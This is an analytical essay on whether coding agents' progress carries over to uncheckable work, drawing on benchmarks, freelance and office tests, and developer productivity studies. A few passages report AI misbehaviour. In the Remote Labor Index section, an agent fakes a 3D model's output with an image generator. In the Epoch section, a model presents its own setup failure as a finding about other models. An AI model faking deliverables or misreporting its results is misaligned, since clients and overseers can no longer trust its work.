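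These scores are rough evidence about judgement. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model can lose points by disagreeing with her when she is wrong. To limit this, the raters discussed their biggest disagreements, and Cooper rechecked her ratings where the best AI judges differed most from her. A model might also score well just by recognizing a critique's style, because critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long ones were almost always strong.

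METR's result on designing evaluations is the more informative of its two. After a year of training on checkable tasks, models moved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar, which suggests that skill at those tasks transfers at least partly, unless companies also trained the models on something similar to designing evaluations. But two ratings a year apart can't establish a rate of progress, and Faisal notes that METR has few judgement tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

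Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, though he did not claim that agents can't do them. He welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Kapoor is a well-known sceptic of fast timelines. He and Arvind Narayanan wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

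### The same gap inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees actually assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

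| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's horizons would lead us to expect. The curve worked out earlier for a model with a 40-hour horizon gives a 90% chance of success on three-hour tasks and at least 80% on tasks of up to eight hours. Some of the difference arises because employees sometimes assign vague or impossible tasks and may use older models, but it seems too large for those causes alone.

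However, agents are also improving quickly at real work, from a lower starting point. Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. Whether this is slower than their improvement on METR's tasks depends on the comparison. For the same models, Naam found that task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data supported and 41 times longer than Google's did. According to Faisal, Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. If so, that supports the prediction of slower progress, but the estimate relies on converting scores from one scale to another.

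The results for different kinds of task do not fit the checking argument well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A computer can test whether this code works and how fast it runs, yet agents failed at most of these tasks, probably because the code is intricate and has to work inside a very large system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

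OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded much of the work that is hardest to check. If the November figures exclude the same tasks, they cover only messy work whose result someone could eventually establish, and success on the rest could be lower still.

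### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, doubts that AGI is near for a different reason. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that language models don't get better over time as a human employee does. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used the models for podcast tasks such as rewriting transcripts. The models did a fair job on the first day, but he couldn't teach them his preferences so that they would do better months later.

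Once customers are using a model, companies normally stop changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An agent can therefore carry lessons forward only as text. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next one. No student would play well after only reading the instructions, however good they became.

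The analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words. Much of what an employee learns in the first six months is easier to write down, such as which client hates phone calls or which report the finance director never reads. Notes may be enough for that, and they are easier to share than human memory, because a company can give one agent's notes to a thousand others the same day. With a long context, an agent can also read a firm's entire handbook before each job, which no employee would do.

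OpenAI's September report has some evidence for this reply. Staff said that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Attendance fell during 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. A new employee takes a while to learn a company's private systems, but the agents apparently managed by reading the code and documents each time. The evidence is partly anecdotal, though, and OpenAI may have trained its models on some of its own code.

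The judgement that comes with experience is harder to replace. In METR's small study of its own software, AI agents only matched outside contractors, who were far slower than the maintainers. Those agents were early 2025 models, so the gap between agents and maintainers may have narrowed. But the contractors' results suggest roughly how much familiarity with the software helps, and notes would have to provide most of that benefit for Patel's objection to fail.

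Companies could also regularly retrain a model on records of its own work, but the checking problem would arise again because the records don't show which decisions were good. If an agent approved 400 insurance claims last month, someone would have to tell it which ones it should have refused. Human employees have the same difficulty, but they can learn from a small amount of feedback, such as a disapproving look or a single angry phone call.

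Patel expects a sudden jump in the value of AI if someone solves the problem, because copies of one model working in thousands of jobs could pool what they learn. His argument therefore supports longer timelines only while the problem remains unsolved, and nobody knows how long that will be.

### How many examples a model needs

Language models also need far more examples than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child has heard or read something like 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as much language. Reinforcement learning also takes many attempts at each problem. In the Nvidia setup, the model tried each software problem 64 times in a round, probably far more than a human trainee would need.

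Software offers nearly unlimited examples to learn from, but some other kinds of work offer few. A company may make only two big acquisitions in a decade, and the people who ran the first are expected to do better at the second. A model that needed thousands of scored acquisitions to learn the same lessons would never get that many.

Defenders can answer that the comparison measures the wrong thing. A company trains a model once and uses it for millions of jobs, so the amount of training per job is small. A trained model can also pick up a new format or rule from a few examples in its prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that adding worked examples could make models reason much more thoroughly about an argument and avoid some, but not all, of their mistakes. A child also gets much more than words, including years of sight and touch and whatever evolution has built into the brain.

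These answers are convincing for tasks that resemble something in the training data, but weaker for tasks that don't, where how efficiently a system learns matters most. A good test would be to teach the agent and a new employee a new procedure that exists nowhere on the internet, using the same 20 worked cases.

### What would refute the narrowness argument

The checking argument predicts that progress will be slower on work that nobody can score automatically, so equally fast progress on that work would refute it. Longer time horizons on software tasks can't refute it, and neither can famous mathematical proofs, because computers can check both kinds of work.

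METR could use its evaluation-design task to test whether progress in coding carries over to other work. Every six months, it could ask the newest models and some of its own researchers for designs, remove the names, have other staff rate them all, and count a year later how many it had used. If the models went from almost no usable designs to as many as the researchers within two years, the critics' prediction of slower progress would look wrong, at least for this kind of work. If time horizons on software tasks grew tenfold over the same period and the ratings of AI designs barely moved, the critics would have been right.

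Critics would need to say beforehand which tasks count as uncheckable. Otherwise they could dismiss each success by reclassifying the task as checkable. If companies had trained models on the test tasks, using human or AI graders, a good result would show that models can be trained to do uncheckable work, but it would leave open whether skill at coding carries over without such training.

The insurer's test, which compares a human trainee with an agent that has a notebook, would be enough to assess learning on the job, provided the model stays the same throughout. If the agent improves about as much as the trainee, Patel's objection no longer applies to that job. An agent that improves only when its developer releases a new model would confirm the objection.

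So far, the models' level of performance supports the critics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for employees. But the narrowness argument is about how fast such results will improve, which one round of tests can't measure.

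## How well the same agents do other kinds of work

If coding agents are narrow, they should improve more slowly at work that a computer can't check. Several tests outside software now have results from more than one date, so they can show both how good agents are and how fast they improve. By late 2026, agents had become nearly perfect at precisely stated problems in mathematics and physics. The best agent did about two in five freelance projects as well as a professional, but no agent could meet the standard one research group sets for its own staff.

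### Mathematics and physics

Outside software, mathematics has the clearest standard of success, and the results there are very good. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results by GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, one was the construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been an open question. People prepared the papers with Astra, which translated every proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks each logical step. Generating the text of the successful solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, not counting failed attempts.

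In November, physicists affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Like the Navier–Stokes problem, it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that OpenAI appointed the physicists and had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Both facts matter less than they once would have, because the proof checker Lean guarantees the logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what physicists intended, but that is much less work than reading the whole proof.

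According to eWeek, Gary Marcus applauded Astra's mathematics but objected that the subject offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, unlike cancer research or military strategy. Theoretical physics is a slightly harder test because, although a calculation has a definite answer, usually no program can check the reasoning behind it. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

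About a year earlier, models had done badly on similar work. More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt, a test of unpublished problems like those a capable graduate student might start with. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best early score, 9.1%. Models have clearly improved a lot since then, though the rise from 9% to 98% probably overstates the progress because CritPt's problems may be harder than TheoPhysEval's.

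Laboratory science is harder to check. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that 35 of 322 lab-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (11%) attached to their targets. We can't tell whether 11% is good without knowing how often specialized design software succeeds on the same targets. Still, laboratory tests are far slower than software tests, so automatic checking probably contributed less to this skill than to skill in mathematics.

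### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover, comes closer to testing how well a model learns. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%.

Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for Claude Fable 5.2. The September version of Astra had shown a similar gap between a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and one that did not. If the harness discards this reasoning, a model that discovers on move 12 that a yellow tile reverses the controls may have to discover it again on move 13.

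People remember what they learned a minute ago, so the adapted harness probably gives a better idea of what Astra can do. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. It also measures progress better, because a new harness alone can raise a score a lot. On CritPt, Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a harness for physics research, raised the score of the model Kimi K2.6 from 8% to 21.4%. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to at least 70% with the standard harness, so that improvement must have come mostly from the models.

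OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September version used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so it was not just trying every move. By Chollet's definition, that efficiency looks like real intelligence. However, companies could have trained their models on many similar games once they had seen the format, and under his definition that practice would count against the models.

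Epoch AI tried to separate models' general skill from their prior knowledge by having them play the strategy card game Slay the Spire and then its sequel (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The first game came out nearly a decade ago, and the models know a lot about it. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The researchers then had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026.

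At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Their odds of winning are about 28 times Astra's in the original and 35 times Astra's in the sequel. Astra therefore seems to have lost little by knowing less about the sequel, which suggests that most of its skill was not memorized advice about one game. Because the two games are similar, this shows only that skill can transfer between closely related games.

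### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a real freelance project at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the projects came from verified freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total. Each project includes a client's brief and any files the client supplied, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

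The agents in this test are the same ones that programmers use. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that it runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs. The share of projects they complete successfully has risen quickly:

| Results from | Agent or model | Success rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
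|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the November figures. An early result for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above Opus 4.8's.

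Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of help and scored far lower than Fable 5, so the model mattered too.

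Two failures from July show what the evaluators were looking for. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but it had faked the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

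The fake bathroom also shows why a computer can't yet check this work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set its pass mark so that its verdicts on older models matched people's. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which requires skills the agents lack.

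These agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need for a project increased, so METR's method would not give a meaningful time horizon. The agents still could not transcribe music in July, which a skilled person can do quickly. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Mowshowitz calls the November gain on the index "large and important" and takes it as proof that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were impossible before. That seems right, but he also notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two tests where a judge rates the finished work. A client who hired Fable 5.2 for all 240 projects would also have to find out which 99 were good enough, probably by paying someone to inspect them all.

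### Office work at Epoch AI

Ordinary office work often comes with less precise instructions than a freelance brief. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job with AI agents, but they failed every task he gave them. Epoch AI describes the method as picking tasks people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as the models improve.

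Epoch AI ran a larger version in October. Mantell and Stewart write that six models each attempted 11 tasks across graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information a new employee would get. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against lists of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Epoch AI could hand over a task that scored 100%, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes in anything that scores lower. The researchers warn that a score of 65% may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first.

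The models did best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about those models, though a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

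In November, Hong tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for being hired at Epoch. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's own index of benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

That verdict is less damning than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks that the models have mastered, it could be years before any model passes, even as the models take over more of the job. Many new employees would also fail some of these tasks with only one attempt and no chance to ask questions. A better baseline would be the scores of several recent hires under the same conditions.

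Agents do better on some other tests of office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, Opus 5.5 73.5% and Fable 5.1 68.6%, each with a margin of error of about five points. Surprisingly, Sonnet did at least as well as Fable, although Anthropic recommends Sonnet for well-defined everyday work and Fable for the hardest projects. Sonnet may have done so well because these tasks reward following instructions and formats more than raw ability.

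Operating the software is also becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. But an agent that uses a spreadsheet quickly can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Astra did in Epoch AI's experiment.

### Shops, cafés and live events

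Running a business is the least clearly specified work in any of these tests, and the evidence on it is the thinnest. Wiblin describes vending-machine simulators, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July 2026 he concluded that agents still struggle with complex real-world work. The losses and late rent at the AI-run San Francisco shop mentioned earlier fit that conclusion.

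An agent running a real business has to handle vague goals, incomplete information and employees who may take advantage of it. But a real-world trial takes months and produces one result, which may depend on the location or the weather. Simulators allow hundreds of repeats, but the agent faces only the problems the designers thought of. A convincing trial would put agents in charge of ten kiosks and first-time human managers in charge of ten similar ones, with the same budget, and compare the two groups after six months.

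In November, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other challenges. Mowshowitz describes the research result as interesting and useful, and reports that Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

### Business use and profits

How much companies use AI and gain from it is weak evidence of how capable agents are, because companies also care about price, regulation and the cost of changing how they work. The figures are also mixed. In December 2026 Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of US businesses use AI, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, no more than before. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled,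 and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and more hours. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives an extreme example of price limiting adoption. Robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. AI agents are much cheaper, but if a person has to check and repair everything they produce, a company may save little until the agents' work is almost always good enough. McKinsey's survey also came out before Astra and Fable 5.2, so it can't show what companies will do with them.

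### Transfer or direct training

Agents' progress on the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence here against the narrowness argument. In about a year, they went from completing 6 freelance projects to completing 99, on work that no automatic judge could reliably grade. The failures at Epoch AI and the results on METR's judgement tasks support the critics, because the models were weakest when they had to decide what would be informative or worth showing. But progress on freelance work has been faster than the critics predicted.

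The gains could have come from transfer, meaning that training on code and mathematics also made the models better at ring design and video. Or companies could have trained the models directly on each kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a newsletter built with 14 specialized data companies. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. If a newsletter can obtain such tasks, an AI company can buy many more of them to train its models directly.

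An unreliable AI judge might also be good enough for training. The Center for AI Safety's judge was too generous, but it mostly ranked the models in the right order. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts the average score for a task from the score of each attempt at it. If a judge adds 0.4 to every score, the average also rises by 0.4, so the training signal stays the same. But the judge would need to rank separate attempts at one project, which is harder than ranking whole models. It would also reward convincing fakes like the bathroom picture.

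The best coding models often don't lead in other fields, as they usually should if coding skill were behind most of the progress there. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra led their test overall despite being bad at software engineering. These results suggest that companies emphasize different subjects in training, though the models may also have started with different strengths.

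Robotics offers some evidence of transfer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Mowshowitz quotes the model's result on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, where it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. The lack of explicit training doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, but a language model that beats specialized systems has probably brought some useful skill from elsewhere. Similar training and transfer probably both contributed, but nobody has published the data needed to say how much each did.

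An AI company could test whether coding skill carries over to other work by taking two copies of one model and training only one of them further on code. If human evaluators found that this copy completed many more freelance projects than the other, the skill would have carried over. The company could measure how much direct training adds by training a third copy on both code and freelance work.

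Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could test work that nobody is likely to sell training tasks for, such as planning a small museum's exhibition from its uncatalogued collection. They would write new tasks every six months, keep them secret and have curators grade the results. If agents improved on these tasks as fast as in law and finance, transfer would be the more likely explanation. If they improved only in law and finance, companies would probably have to build training tasks one profession at a time, and could take a long time to reach small ones.

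## Whether coding agents make programmers more productive

Most programmers work alongside coding agents instead of leaving whole projects to them. The feedback claim, that coding agents will speed up the research leading to AGI, depends partly on how much the agents help these programmers. Some forecasts start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. If a project limited only by the amount of human work would take six years without AI, an uplift of 3 would cut it to two years, and an uplift of 1.4 would cut it to a little over four. Both uplift figures come from one 2026 survey, which asked the same people about their work in different ways.

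"Productive" can refer to four things: how quickly someone finishes a given piece of work, how much that work matters to their team or employer, how much software reaches users, and how much money the business makes from it. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that agents increase the amount of code programmers write. The amount of software reaching users has risen much less, and the trials and field studies below did not measure earnings.

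### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In early 2025, AI tools slowed down a group of experienced programmers who believed the tools had sped them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran this trial at METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

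Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut, perhaps because earlier trials on small, artificial tasks had found large speed-ups.

These developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made. That is hard to judge from experience, because a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time.

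The trial's main weakness is its unusual setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues thought AI could well produce large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The result is also out of date for current tools, since Claude Code was only a research preview when the trial began. The 39-point gap between the speed-up developers believed they got and the measured effect is still useful.

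### A second trial that developers avoided

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

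By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another never completed the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

This kind of selection can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds from the trial the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 10%.

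METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part, though METR attributes their reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI. Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' expectations therefore had some basis, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks were ones where AI helps more. But 12% is far below the speed-ups people usually report, so AI would have to save much more time on the missing tasks to explain the whole gap.

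### Speed and value in the May 2026 survey

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

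AI can increase speed more than value because people choose different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. Suppose a researcher could build an interactive chart in 20 hours by hand or in one hour with an agent, a 20-fold speed-up. If the chart is worth only two hours of her time, she would not have made it by hand, and with the agent she gets two hours' worth of value from one hour's work.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) generalizes this by showing that, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between two speed-ups. The lower bound is the speed-up on the tasks a person would have done without AI, which leaves out the benefit of switching to other tasks. The upper bound is the speed-up on the tasks the person does now, which counts the chart as a 20-fold gain. The paper calls jobs like the chart "Cadillac tasks". METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples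 from his workplace, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

The same problem affects estimates based on agent transcripts. In an exploratory analysis of such transcripts, METR (2026) treated the time saved as a soft upper bound on the true gain, since someone who does a set of tasks ten times faster probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

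The survey's main weakness is that it relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were wrong in the first trial. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among the open-source developers in its trial. The people and tasks were different, so both results could be right, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt the survey. METR's staff, who know the earlier result best, reported the lowest gains of any group.

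The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. We can't work out the right median from this, but forecasters should not take people's claims to work three times faster at face value. The same caution applies to AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

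### One task for everyone

In its November pilot, METR no longer asked anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

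This design avoids two problems of the second trial. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and nobody had to give up AI. Its main weakness is that it covers only one task, which suits agents unusually well because anyone can time a script to see whether a change helped. It also measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the total gain over working without AI.

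It is tempting to multiply the 1.8 by an earlier estimate to get that total. But the earlier trials used different people and tasks, and a model that is much better at speeding up scripts may be only slightly better at fixing a mature open-source project. Converting all the results to speed-up factors makes the difference in what they measure easier to see:

| METR study | Comparison | Speed-up factor |
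|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | AI or no AI, own tasks | 0.84 |
| Trial, from August 2025, returning developers | AI or no AI, own tasks | 1.22 (interval 0.92 to 1.61) |
| Same trial, new developers | AI or no AI, own tasks | 1.04 (interval 0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, early 2026 | Respondents' guess about working without AI | 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, one fixed task | 1.8 |

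The rise from 0.84 to 1.22 probably reflects real improvement, because the returning developers came from the original group. The second interval is too wide to show how large the improvement was.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies avoid the artificial conditions of a trial, but people in them decide whether to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

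The company reached its public target in ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI's share of the doubling is less clear. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the data cannot show whether AI caused it. The heaviest users gained about threefold and the lightest gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

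The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects and suggests that the two results conflict less than they seem to. The company also set no limit on its spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and it did not rise among developers who took up AI. But someone has to notice a bad change before undoing it, and people were looking less closely. Each reviewer's load doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The absence of a rise in undone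 changes is good evidence against a sudden increase in broken code, but weak evidence about whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people about AI-written pull requests, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. This is also self-reported, but noticing a longer queue is much easier than estimating how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

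### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 a developer who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately. Their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unsupervised were:

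| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Productivity gains are smaller on measures further removed from writing code. Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

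Even then, people may not use what developers release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. This doesn't prove the extra apps are bad, since people have limited time for apps and may not have found the good ones yet.

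The 30% may be too low as a measure of finished output. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. The calculation also leaves out developers who had no releases in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so it misses anyone whom AI helped to release something after a long gap. But people may also take up an agent just as they begin a busy project, which would make AI look more effective than it is. Matching on recent activity reduces that problem but can't remove it. The study also covers only public code, and all its developers adopted their tools before 2026, so it provides little evidence about Fable-class models.

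### How review absorbs a gain in speed

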